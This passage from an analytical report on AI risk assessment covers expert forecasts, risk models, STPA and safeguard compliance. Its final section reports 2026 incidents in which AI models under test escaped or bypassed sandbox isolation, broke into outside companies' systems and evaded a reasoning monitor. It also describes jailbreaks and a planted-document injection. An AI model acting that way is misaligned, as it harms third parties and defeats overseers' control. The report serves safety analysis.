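But suppose Expert E's original answer was 0.4 because E believed that the classifier misses 10% of attempts when it is running and expected the company to have switched it off for a third of attempts, which gives $1/3 + 2/3 \times 0.1 = 0.4$. The facilitator explained that the question was only about a classifier in force, so E changed the answer to 0.1. That was the right answer to the question, and the panel now agrees much better. But the model no longer includes E's expectation that the classifier would be off for a third of attempts, unless the facilitator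 recorded it as a separate question.

### Biological risk with and without safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of AI and biological weapons by the Forecasting Research Institute. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers from think tanks. Of the 46 experts, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

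Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for each of thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached particular test results by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. For the safeguard questions, respondents assumed that AI had enabled either a tenth or half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

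| What experts assumed | Median annual risk | Expected deaths a year, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

The last column multiplies each probability by 100,000 deaths. It is a minimum, since the epidemic could be far worse.

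The bottom row combines two sets of safeguards. First, AI companies had to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that outsiders could not download them, and adopt measures against jailbreaks. Second, major economies had to legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute describes these measures as "being in place", but its summary includes no compliance rate for either set and no instruction to assume that governments enforced the screening law or that AI companies maintained their defences. Respondents could therefore have pictured anything from perfect enforcement to a law that many suppliers ignored.

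On the face of it, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk and the safeguards remove 0.85 of them, or nearly nine-tenths. That subtraction is less secure than it looks. DNA screening would also hinder attackers who don't use AI, so some of the reduction may come from the 0.3% that was there at the start. If screening halved that part to 0.15%, AI would still be adding 0.25 points after the safeguards, and they would have removed about three-quarters of its contribution. (The figures are also medians, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median expert's view of the difference.)

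The study calls the 0.3% a baseline, but one of its charts labels the starting point as unconditional. If so, the figure already includes whatever chance respondents gave to AI becoming dangerous by 2028, so it isn't the risk in a world without AI. Suppose a single expert held both median views and gave the virology result a 10% chance. By the formula above, the risk without that result would be 0.17%, so the result would multiply the risk by nine, not five. If the expert gave the result a 20% chance, the risk without it would have to be zero.

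Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts' 1.5% forecast doesn't quite apply to this result, because it came from a question about the capability alone, and o3 was a proprietary model with safeguards. The safeguard questions were about non-experts making influenza virus, which is a much more demanding condition than doing well on a written test.

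The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a later survey about a randomised trial, run by Active Site in mid-2025, of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. After respondents saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range, and most went down slightly. They also predicted that if a repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied people's success by five, the risk of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. This prediction gives a rough way to relate a measurable test result to a harm that nobody can measure in advance. Seeing the evidence and each other's forecasts brought respondents closer to agreement, though they could still all be wrong.

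### Computer worms and three release policies

Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the non-profit research organisation GovAI, applied conditional forecasts to cyberattacks in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. They studied worms that destroy or encrypt data, such as NotPetya, which they estimate did about $10 billion of damage in 2017. They think the hardest part of building one is the "elite exploit", their term for a way to break into widely used software that gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without any user clicking on anything.

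The survey's central condition is that a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to advanced AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, to develop elite exploits. Unless a question stated otherwise, respondents assumed that anyone could download the AI models and that the models had no safeguards.

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people and paid participants about $700 each on average. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 8 cybersecurity experts answered, though two of the experts completed only a shorter version. In the second wave, during December 2025 and January 2026, all 13 superforecasters answered again but only 4 experts did. Halstead and Righetti had recruited the experts mainly because they were available, and some of these experts had commented on drafts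 of the report.

The survey approached the risk from two directions. Respondents first estimated the inputs to a small risk model with five classes of attacker, from amateurs to states. For each class $i$ they estimated the probability $c_i$ that it could launch a damaging worm and the probability $w_i$ that at least one member would be willing to. The model combines the classes with the OR-gate rule:

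$$P(\text{at least one attack in a year}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - c_i w_i)$$

Multiplying this by the damage from an attack gives the expected loss. Halstead and Righetti supplied the damage figure themselves, a range of $1 billion to $150 billion. The AI capability raised the expected loss from the first major worm by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

Respondents also estimated the risk directly, without using a risk model. The median expert put the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% if AI had the capability, 3.5 times the roughly 12% without it. The median superforecaster gave 15%, three times the roughly 5% without it.

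Estimates were much larger when another question asked respondents to spread their probabilities over different amounts of total damage. The median expert's expected loss for 2026 was about $15 billion even without the AI capability, and the median superforecaster's was $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti find these totals implausible because they are about ten times what the historical record implies. Much of the excess may come from small probabilities of extreme damage. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If such an event cost $3 trillion, that one answer would add $3 billion to the expected loss. An answer of 0.01% would add only $0.3 billion, and hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between the two probabilities.

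The first wave also compared three policies, all assuming that AI had the capability. Under the default, models were downloadable and had no safeguards. Under the second, models were proprietary, and companies trained them to refuse dangerous requests and protected them against jailbreaks. Under the third, selected defenders, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta, had a version without refusals for four months, while the public had only the guarded version. After that, anyone could download the model without safeguards.

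The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought each alternative would reduce the chance of a $10 billion attack. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect. Many thought that refusals and jailbreak defences would stop mainly less skilled attackers, while more sophisticated groups would get around them, or steal the model and sell exploits as a service. Several doubted that four months was long enough for defenders to find and fix so many weaknesses. Some argued that the eventual release would cancel the benefit.

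Halstead and Righetti call the work a pilot and treat its figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. Their survey left out the middle steps of the IDEA procedure, in which respondents discuss their answers with each other and revise them after seeing other people's reasons. They suggest that a future version could use the Delphi method, where experts answer in several rounds and see each other's anonymous reasons between rounds.

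Whether the condition is met turned out to depend on safeguards. Halstead and Righetti write that exploit development improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. They think it is hard to rule out that a downloadable model of that level without safeguards would meet their condition. But no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was public when they wrote, so they do not count the condition as met. If those safeguards failed on a large scale, or if someone published the model, their higher estimate would apply instead of their lower one, without any advance in AI.

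### A network with the defences drawn in

Both surveys treat a safeguard policy as a single package. A Bayesian network that Jackson and others proposed in January 2026 instead represents controls and defensive capabilities as separate nodes, alongside the attackers' capabilities. Jackson and colleagues aim to turn a company's or regulator's threshold for cyber risk into a probability that could trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment or a compulsory audit.

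The worked example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that appears to come from someone the victim trusts. The modellers start with a verbal threshold, which is met if AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can block the attacks or recover from them, or if it shifts the threat dramatically. They break this into kinds of activity, including social engineering (tricking people instead of breaking software), and then break social engineering down until they reach measurable variables. For phishing, these include how well the AI writes, how believable the message is, who the attacker is, how often defences detect the message and how quickly defenders adapt. The final node in the illustrative network is whether an employee opens the malicious email.

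The next step is to find evidence for each node. On the attacker's side, Heiding and colleagues (2024) found in an experiment that 54% of recipients clicked on links in phishing emails that AI had researched and written. The click rate was about the same for emails by human experts, and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. On the defenders' side, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing emails in the same study, with no false alarms.

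The published case stops short of a filled-in network, so the following calculation uses those figures only to show how one would work. Suppose an email filter performs as well as the detector did, and that employees fall for 54% of the AI-written emails that reach them. The chance that an email succeeds is then

$$0.0275 \times 0.54 \approx 0.015$$

The modellers' list of evidence for defences also includes a realistic assessment of their cost and the "probability of proper application". Suppose one target in five has no working filter. The chance becomes

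$$0.8 \times 0.015 + 0.2 \times 0.54 \approx 0.12$$

That is eight times as high, and the unprotected fifth accounts for nine-tenths of it. An analyst who entered only the detector's test result would have missed most of the risk.

Where data are scarce, experts fill in the probabilities, and the modeller treats each expert's confidence as if it were a number of past observations. In the simplest case, if an expert's estimate $p_0$ counts as $n_0$ observations and a test then finds $k$ failures in $n$ tries, the updated estimate is

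$$p = \frac{n_0 p_0 + k}{n_0 + n}$$

In the running example, experts estimated the classifier's failure probability at 0.05. Suppose a new test finds 12 failures in 60 attempts. If the model counts the expert estimate as 40 observations, the failure probability rises to 0.14 and the harm to 0.028 events a year. If it counts the estimate as 400 observations, the probability rises only to 0.07 and the harm to 0.014. The result therefore depends on the panel's confidence as well as its estimate, and overconfident experts will make the model slower to respond to new evidence of failures.

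The ban on loops is a problem here because attackers rewrite their messages when filters improve, and defenders then update the filters. A common workaround is to give every variable a separate copy for each month and draw arrows from one month to the next. This removes the loop, but modelling twelve months requires twelve copies of the network.

The size of the probability tables is also a problem. If the five phishing variables had four states each and all pointed to the final node, that node's table would need $4^5 = 1{,}024$ rows, so modellers have to limit the number of arrows or assume simple rules for how the causes combine. Even a complete network would end with an employee opening an email, and the modeller would still have to connect that to serious damage. There is no standard way yet to turn AI test results into probabilities for the nodes.

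### Why the comparison may be worth more than the levels

For safeguards that don't exist yet or are outside the developer's control, the practical alternative to a structured forecast is an unstructured one. Governments will make decisions about DNA screening with or without a numerical estimate. Halstead and Righetti argue that qualitative judgements are also biased, and that numbers at least make them precise enough for people to see where they disagree. Their own survey found broad agreement on the size of the risk but sharp disagreement about how willing states would be to launch a worm, which gives researchers a specific question to investigate.

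The strongest support for using expert judgement comes from estimates of how much an AI capability would multiply a risk. Experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on this ratio for a $10 billion worm attack, although experts put the chance of an attack at 41% if AI had the capability and superforecasters put it at 15%. Someone who is too pessimistic about cyberattacks in general will probably be too pessimistic both with and without the capability, so much of the error cancels when one estimate is divided by the other. A company choosing between two safeguard policies needs this ratio more than the absolute probability.

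The agreement could instead come from the 16-page briefing that every respondent in the worm study received, which was based on an earlier version of the report. Halstead and Righetti removed their own probabilities from the briefing to avoid influencing anyone, but it still presented their account of the threat, so the thirteen superforecasters were not thirteen independent sources. A ratio also doesn't help with a decision that depends on an absolute limit, such as whether expected harm is below the threshold $T$ in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

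Researchers still use the method. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which respondents answered many of the questions under specified scenarios for AI progress, so that the researchers could partly isolate the risk from rapid progress. There is still little evidence on how accurate such forecasts have been.

### A safeguard that respondents imagine as working

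A respondent who reads that companies have adopted jailbreak defences will probably assume the defences are running, and won't think of switched-off classifiers or unscreened orders unless the question mentions them. If so, a forecast conditional on such a policy accounts for some safeguard failure, because respondents know about jailbreaks, but little or no compliance failure.

Nobody seems to have directly tested how respondents read these conditions. The comments in the worm study are consistent with the worry, since respondents wrote about attackers who get past safeguards, steal models or find jailbreaks. The reported comment closest to describing a company that fails to do what it promised was that red-teaming requirements can be "safety-washing", a show of safety without the substance.

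The size of the possible error is easy to work out for the biological study. Suppose the median expert's 0.4% assumed that the safeguards were fully in force, and that in reality they were absent a fifth of the time, leaving the risk at 1.25% during those periods. The average risk would be

$$0.8 \times 0.4\% + 0.2 \times 1.25\% = 0.57\%$$

The increase over the starting 0.3% would be 0.27 percentage points instead of 0.1. The median makes the problem harder to spot, because if 30 of the 46 experts assumed perfect enforcement and the other 16 allowed for lapses and gave higher figures, the median would still fall among the 30 lower answers.

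One reply is to write the imperfection into the question, as Halstead and Righetti did. In their question, five red-teamers working together full-time for a week could not find a universal jailbreak, but ten working for two months could. After release, companies had a voluntary goal of leaving no new universal jailbreak unpatched for more than two weeks in any three-month period. Respondents who read this carefully could not imagine a perfect safeguard. If a company only just met the goal, and attackers knew about the jailbreak, the classifier in the running example would stop nothing for two weeks in thirteen. Its average failure probability would rise from 0.05 to about 0.2, and the harm from 0.01 to 0.04 events a year.

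The survey's imperfect safeguard was probably still much stronger than the ones companies had in place. Five people working for a week put in about 200 hours, while the UK AI Security Institute's red team reportedly needed only about six with ChatGPT. The two-week goal was also voluntary, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether companies would meet it.

Another reply is that a well-chosen condition deliberately leaves the respondent to estimate compliance. If the condition is "a legal requirement to screen orders", an expert who knows the DNA industry can allow for suppliers who ignore the law. Many biosecurity specialists have some idea of how suppliers behave, so the objection is weaker for that part of the biological study. It is stronger for the part about AI companies, since few virologists know how often a company's classifier is off because of a faulty update or an exemption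 for a large customer, and the companies themselves may not keep count.

A facilitator can also split the question in two, asking one group for the risk when the safeguards are in force and asking people who operate such systems how often they are not. The facilitator then combines the answers as in the phishing calculation. This keeps Expert E's missing third in the model. It also shows how little anyone may know about how often safeguards are not in force, which everyone can overlook when asked a single question about safeguards "in place".

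## The case against precise probabilities

If a facilitator asks a panel for a probability, the panel will supply one, however little its members know. Some researchers see this as a reason not to ask. In their view, a figure such as 0.01 harmful events a year implies knowledge that nobody has, and readers will trust it too much. Some of them would use coarser numbers. Others would study how a company controls its AI system without estimating how likely harm is.

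### Bands a factor of ten wide

Nuclear and aerospace engineers call their quantitative method probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps the method's scenarios and steps but has assessors estimate orders of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an exact probability for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise. They describe their aim as "a mediocre answer to the right question" and would rather cover many kinds of harm roughly than a few in depth.

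Assessors look for scenarios by going through the system's "aspects". These include its capabilities (such as planning), its knowledge of dangerous fields, its affordances (the tools and access it has), and the parts of the world it could damage, from people's health to the biosphere. For each aspect, assessors ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level and everything else stayed the same. They consider both harm from the system's mistakes and harm it could cause by doing something well.

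Each scenario becomes a path with six elements. In one of the paper's examples, the source is an AI system's ability to add outside documents to its own knowledge base. The hazard is that an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. In an intermediate step, the system processes and stores the document. The danger spreads when the system retrieves it while answering an ordinary query. The system then sends confidential data to an outsider, and the path ends in harm to people's privacy.

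Assessors rate each outcome on two scales. Severity runs from HSL-1, which starts at one death or \$10 million in damage, to HSL-6, which starts at 500 million deaths. Likelihood runs from LL-8, a chance of at least one in ten, down to LL-0, for events that are practically impossible. Each level between them covers a factor of ten. To estimate likelihood, assessors split the path into steps, as in this simplified formula:

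$$P(\text{harmful scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misused} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misused})$$

The formula treats misuse as something that either happens or doesn't, which can mislead an assessor when many people attempt it. In the running example, the capability exists, about one attempt a year gets past the safeguards, and each assisted attempt has a 0.01 chance of causing harm. The annual chance of harm is about 1% with the safeguards and 86% if they all fail. The formula instead gives 0.6% and 1%, which makes the safeguards appear to matter little. The 0.6% is the 63% chance of at least one assisted attempt in a year multiplied by 0.01, and the 1% is the same calculation with misuse certain. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to allow for how often each step has a chance to occur. Here that means the last factor has to cover all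 of the year's assisted attempts, not just one.

The assessor starts by recording the guardrails that the system has or is assumed to have, and these form the background to every scenario. Later, the assessor uses test results as evidence about single steps in a scenario. If a red team gets past a safety filter 30% of the time, the assessor can treat that as partial evidence for the step in which an attacker evades the safety rules, after considering how closely the test resembles real use. An assessor could add a step in which the filter is switched off, but the formula has no separate factor for it. Wisakanto and colleagues themselves warn that a whole assessment may be invalid if its assumptions about safeguards are wrong.

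A lookup table converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The next table applies it to the billion-dollar events in the running example, which are a tenth of the harmful events and fall into HSL-2. (The million-dollar events are too small for the scale.)

| What the analyst assumes | Billion-dollar events a year | Likelihood level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
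| The safeguards work as tested and fail independently | 0.001 | LL-5 | 3 |
| Skilled attackers tend to beat both the classifier and monitoring | 0.00235 | LL-6 | 4 |
| The classifier is off | 0.02 | LL-7 | 5 |
| Every safeguard fails | 0.2 | LL-8 | 5 |

The levels suit the quality of the evidence. The earlier simulation gave a 90% range of 0.0015 to 0.067 harmful events a year, or 0.00015 to 0.0067 for billion-dollar events. That range covers LL-5 and LL-6, so a company that reported a risk level of "3 or 4" would be about as precise as its evidence allows.

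But the levels also hide differences that matter for safeguards. A company whose classifier is off already has a risk level of 5, and would stay at 5 if it also lost screening and monitoring, although the risk would be ten times higher. The estimate in the top row is so close to a boundary that a 1% increase would raise the level from 3 to 4.

The way the framework combines scenarios creates a similar problem. The headline figure on its report card is the highest risk level of any scenario. If a company had ten equally likely scenarios at level 4 and a new safeguard eliminated nine of them, the headline figure would still be 4.

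### Unsafe control actions

Engineers used risk matrices, which are tables that combine severity with likelihood, long before anyone applied them to AI. Leveson (2019), in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, argues that likelihood is "impossible to predict with any accuracy" because historical data describe older systems and people change how they use a system after it is designed. Some of her objections apply to the levels above. For instance, very different risks can receive the same rating, and the width of the bands can affect the ranking. Her complaint about vague categories applies less, because Wisakanto and colleagues define their likelihood levels numerically.

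Leveson's most important objection is that assessors leave out some causes of accidents. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, relying on duplicate hardware and careful software development. Duplicate hardware protects against parts wearing out, but it doesn't help if the design is wrong. She writes that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. Risk assessments also often assume that pilots will respond correctly, even though investigators often blame pilots after an accident.

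She proposes to look for such omissions with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. In a passage quoted in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), she attributes accidents to "inadequate control or enforcement" of safety constraints at each level of a system's development and operation. The analyst therefore studies enforcement too. If a company has a rule that the classifier must stay on, an STPA analyst asks who can switch it off, who would find out, and what that person could do about it. Using 0.05 in the event tree means assuming that the rule is enforced.

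The analyst starts by identifying the losses to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The analyst then diagrams who or what gives commands, what they control, and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst asks when giving, withholding or mistiming it would create a hazard. These cases are called unsafe control actions. The analyst then works out how each one could happen, even with competent people and working equipment.

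*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to AI agents that write code inside an imaginary AI company, reconstructed from public documents. The company's safety team can issue a command that shuts down a running agent. One unsafe control action is to issue it after the agent has done something harmful. This could happen because the team sees the danger but has to wait for others to decide, or because the warning sits in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues describe these delays as flaws in the system's design, whereas most older methods look for component failures.

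The same analysis applies to monitoring in the running example. Suppose the company gave monitoring a failure probability of 0.2 because the software flags 80% of the attempts that reach it. The software raises an alarm after half an hour and a reviewer confirms it within two hours, but only a manager can close an account, and the manager replies the next morning. Attackers need only four hours to get what they want, so monitoring stops nobody, even though the software, the reviewer and the manager all do their jobs. Its real failure probability is 1, which raises the estimate of harm from 0.01 to 0.05 events a year. The company's test would not reveal this, because it counted alarms rather than attacks stopped.

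An analyst using STPA can work out, without any probabilities, that someone must be able to close an account within three and a half hours of the alarm. If the company can afford only one improvement, though, it needs probabilities to choose which. Removing the delay would reduce the harm from 0.05 to 0.01 events a year, while a classifier that missed half as many attempts would reduce it only to 0.025. The event tree makes this comparison easy, but only after someone has noticed the delay.

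The evidence that STPA finds what other methods miss comes mostly from people who use it. Leveson calls her own evidence anecdotal. In her most striking case, a new naval vessel went into service after her team's analysis had been ignored, and within two months it collided with a nuclear submarine in a way that resembled one of the team's scenarios. The resemblance is weaker evidence if the analysis listed hundreds of scenarios, since a long list will contain something similar to many accidents. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a published sketch of an AI safety case and found that it can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. Mylius recommends using STPA alongside capability thresholds and model evaluations rather than replacing them.

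Leveson would keep the risk matrix but redefine likelihood as the strength of the potential controls. An analyst would then judge how well designers could control a hazard instead of guessing how often it will occur. This is easier to assess early in a project, before the design is finished. But a hazard could get a good rating because strong controls are possible, so somebody must still check that the company built them and keeps them working.

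### When there is no history to count

Carlucci and colleagues accept that quantitative models suit cyberattacks better than loss of control, their own subject, because security researchers have a standard list of the steps in an attack and decades of data on attackers. In loss of control, people can no longer check, reverse or stop what AI systems do in time to prevent serious harm. There is no agreed list of the steps that lead to it, no catastrophic case has ever occurred, and tests of a model's tendency to cause one are still immature.

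A clean record is weak evidence about the rate of rare events, even where the steps are known. Suppose the company in the running example has gone three years without a harmful event. If the true rate were 2 a year, this record would have a chance of $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%, so the company can be fairly sure that the rate is lower. If the rate were 0.5 a year, the chance would be 22%, and the record could easily be luck. To rule out a rate of 0.1 a year or higher with 95% confidence, the company would need thirty years without a harmful event, and the model would change many times in that period.

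Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank the hazards they found or to say how likely they are. They write that estimates made from public documents alone would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They leave the ranking to people inside a developer who can see its incident records, its monitoring volumes and how much code its reviewers check. Their objection is to the evidence available to outsiders, so a developer could partly answer it by publishing such data.

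Leaving out likelihood makes it harder to decide which hazards to fix. Their method produces a list of candidate problems, and they have not confirmed that any of them occurs in practice. They also acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. A company with fifty hazards and money to fix five must still choose, and if nobody estimates likelihood openly, the people choosing will estimate it privately.

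### Risk ratings in words

AI developers have mostly sorted models by capability instead of estimating how likely harm is. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk Tiers*, a memo based on an expert meeting in Oxford, that capability tests are fairly simple to run and avoid the uncertainty of such estimates. But a capability tier doesn't show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. Wisakanto and colleagues object that developers' safety frameworks lack numerical thresholds, which leaves room for loose interpretation. The European Code of Practice also accepts verbal estimates.

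In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025) argues more generally that verbal assessments often mix facts with preferences. Suppose two managers both expect 0.01 harmful events a year at their company. One wants to launch the model and calls the risk low, while the other calls it high. Someone who reads only their ratings can't tell whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much risk to accept.

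She thinks a bigger problem is that verbal assessments generally ignore dependencies between failures. One of her examples is the "perfect storm" in which three storms met off the coast of Maine and did much more damage than they would have one after another. If skilled attackers tend to beat both the classifier and monitoring, a company could overlook that link and call its risk "very low", and nobody reading the rating would have a reason to check for it.

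Using numbers doesn't automatically solve either problem, since a numerical model can also assume independence and preferences can also affect its estimates. When assessors still disagree after discussion, Wisakanto and colleagues have them record the highest estimate to avoid understating the risk, and Clymer and colleagues choose cautious inputs for the same reason. Paté-Cornell would keep the estimate neutral and let the decision maker add caution afterwards. Still, unlike a one-word rating, the event tree gives a figure for monitoring, 0.2, so readers can ask whether it applies to attempts that have already beaten the classifier.

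Paté-Cornell argues that analysts can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by finding evidence about the separate steps leading to it. The designers of the first nuclear power plants had no operating history, so they used data from the US Navy's submarine reactors. This argument applies well to AI misuse, where phishing experiments, red-team results and records of past cyberattacks can provide similar evidence. It applies less well to loss of control, because analysts can't multiply the probabilities of steps that nobody has been able to list.

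She accepts verbal judgement in emergencies and when the right response is obvious. For example, a company that finds an old interface with no safeguards should close it without first estimating how many attackers would use it.

Caputo and colleagues recommend that developers use numerical estimates where they can, and they name cybersecurity as a promising field for this. Where the uncertainty is too large, they recommend defining tiers by scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions below it. Tiers based on capabilities alone are their last resort. A company that followed this advice might report 0.01 harmful events a year from misuse and a middle tier for loss of control. It would then have no way to add the two together or to decide which one a new safeguard should address.

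## How often safeguards are not in force

In the running example, switching the classifier off raises the estimate from 0.01 to 0.2 harmful events a year. If the classifier were off a little over 5% of the time, or about 19 days a year, the average would double to 0.02. Most of the models described so far in effect assume that it is never off.

To calculate a compliance failure rate, an assessor needs to know in how many cases the plan required a safeguard and how many of those cases went ahead without it. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed that their AI models had attacked outside companies during tests of hacking ability. Anthropic and OpenAI also published long, unusually detailed accounts of which safeguards had been missing, but these accounts don't include both numbers.

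### An open connection at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic tests hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. It runs these tests without the classifiers that guard its public models, to measure what the model itself can do, so the main safeguard is isolation from the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company believed that exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing firm, had no internet access, and told the models so in its prompts. A misunderstanding between the two firms had left the connection open, and models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

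This was a compliance failure in the strict sense, because the plan required isolation and it was not in force. No model had to defeat a safeguard. The missing classifiers don't count as a compliance failure, since Anthropic had left them off on purpose.

Neither firm noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic began to look only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July. It started reviewing transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day had identified the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught these incidents. The two victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed them either.

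Anthropic (2026) later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Staff found the relevant transcripts about seven months later, in August, while assembling material for an outside review. The incident dates don't establish how long the gap lasted, because they show when a model did damage through the open connection, not when the connection first opened or whether it stayed open throughout.

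Meta had the same problem with the same contractor. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same issue Anthropic had disclosed, and that no model had escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment meant for such tests. Meta's statement, as quoted by Reuters and the blogger Willison (2026), doesn't give how long the misconfiguration lasted or how many runs Meta checked. ComplexDiscovery adds that Irregular also operated the environment in a separate incident involving OpenAI. Because the three companies shared a contractor, their incidents are not independent evidence of how often isolation is missing.

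### Six runs in 141,006, or seven in 481 million

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Six runs led to an intrusion, and four of those were attempts at the same exercise that hit the same organisation. The overall rate of about one intrusion per 23,500 runs looks like a compliance failure rate.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Those incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million.

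The apparent rate has fallen by a factor of nearly 3,000, although the safeguard was no better and the number of known incidents went up. Neither fraction measures compliance, which depends on the share of supposedly isolated runs that had an open connection, whether or not the model used it. Anthropic deliberately included a much wider set of runs in the second search, and its counts of six and seven cover only runs that ended in an attack on a real organisation.

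The published counts fit very different compliance failure rates. Suppose, for illustration, that all 141,006 runs were meant to be isolated and 2,000 of them had an open connection. The compliance failure rate would be 1.4%, and 0.3% of the unprotected runs would have ended in an attack. If 60,000 had an open connection instead, the compliance failure rate would be 43%, and only 0.01% of the unprotected runs would have ended in an attack. In the first case, the company would mainly need to find out why its models attack so readily, while in the second its isolation would be failing on a large scale.

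The number of known incidents is a minimum, because the searches can miss some, as the first one did. Anthropic tested whether its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the attacks. They would have missed the attack by the model Mythos 5, because its reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports other departures from the company's own rules, mostly without counts. Anthropic found that models had used various misconfigured sandboxes in its internal tests, though none of these cases compromised a system outside the sandbox. A "fraction of runs" had also accidentally trained a model on its own written reasoning, which Anthropic tries hard to avoid because it may teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

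During a freeze of about a month that began in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments it was using to train its models. The faults included misconfiguration, broken tasks and tasks on which a model could cheat, so the figure doesn't measure the share of safeguards that were off. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms. A requirement for human review may therefore be met, with a reviewer looking at every flag, while faulty environments stay in use.

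### Isolation that was in force and failed

OpenAI's incident had a similar result, but its isolation was in place and the agents (models working on their own over many steps) defeated it. In July 2026 they got out of a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

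In an event tree, OpenAI's incident belongs in the probability that a safeguard fails. The safeguard was running as planned, but OpenAI's tests had made the company too confident in it. Checking the settings before each run might have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but it would not have prevented this one.

OpenAI's monitoring is harder to classify. The company had software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests in question. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a rule had required monitoring there, so the omission looks like a gap in the plan rather than a departure from it. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all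 training and tests in which a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Leaving the monitor off would now be a compliance failure, but apparently wasn't one then, so a company can have a low compliance failure rate because it requires very little.

OpenAI staff also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent break the rules by reaching the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced the activity to a test but decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's technical report gives the rest of the sequence. After another alert on 5 July, the security team took the affected system offline and repaired it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI finally stopped the tests in response to an alert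 on 19 July, which came three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in and 22 days after the June alert.

A modeller who counted alarms would record the June alert as a success, as with the slow manager in the earlier example. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. With this rule, an analyst could count how often staff let a run continue when they should have paused it. There was no such rule in June, so the decision then was a judgement that turned out badly.

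| Tests | Safeguard assumed | Actual state | How long | Runs reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, built by Irregular | Isolation from the internet | Open by mistake | First known attack in January; tests stopped on 23 July | 141,006, then about 481 million |
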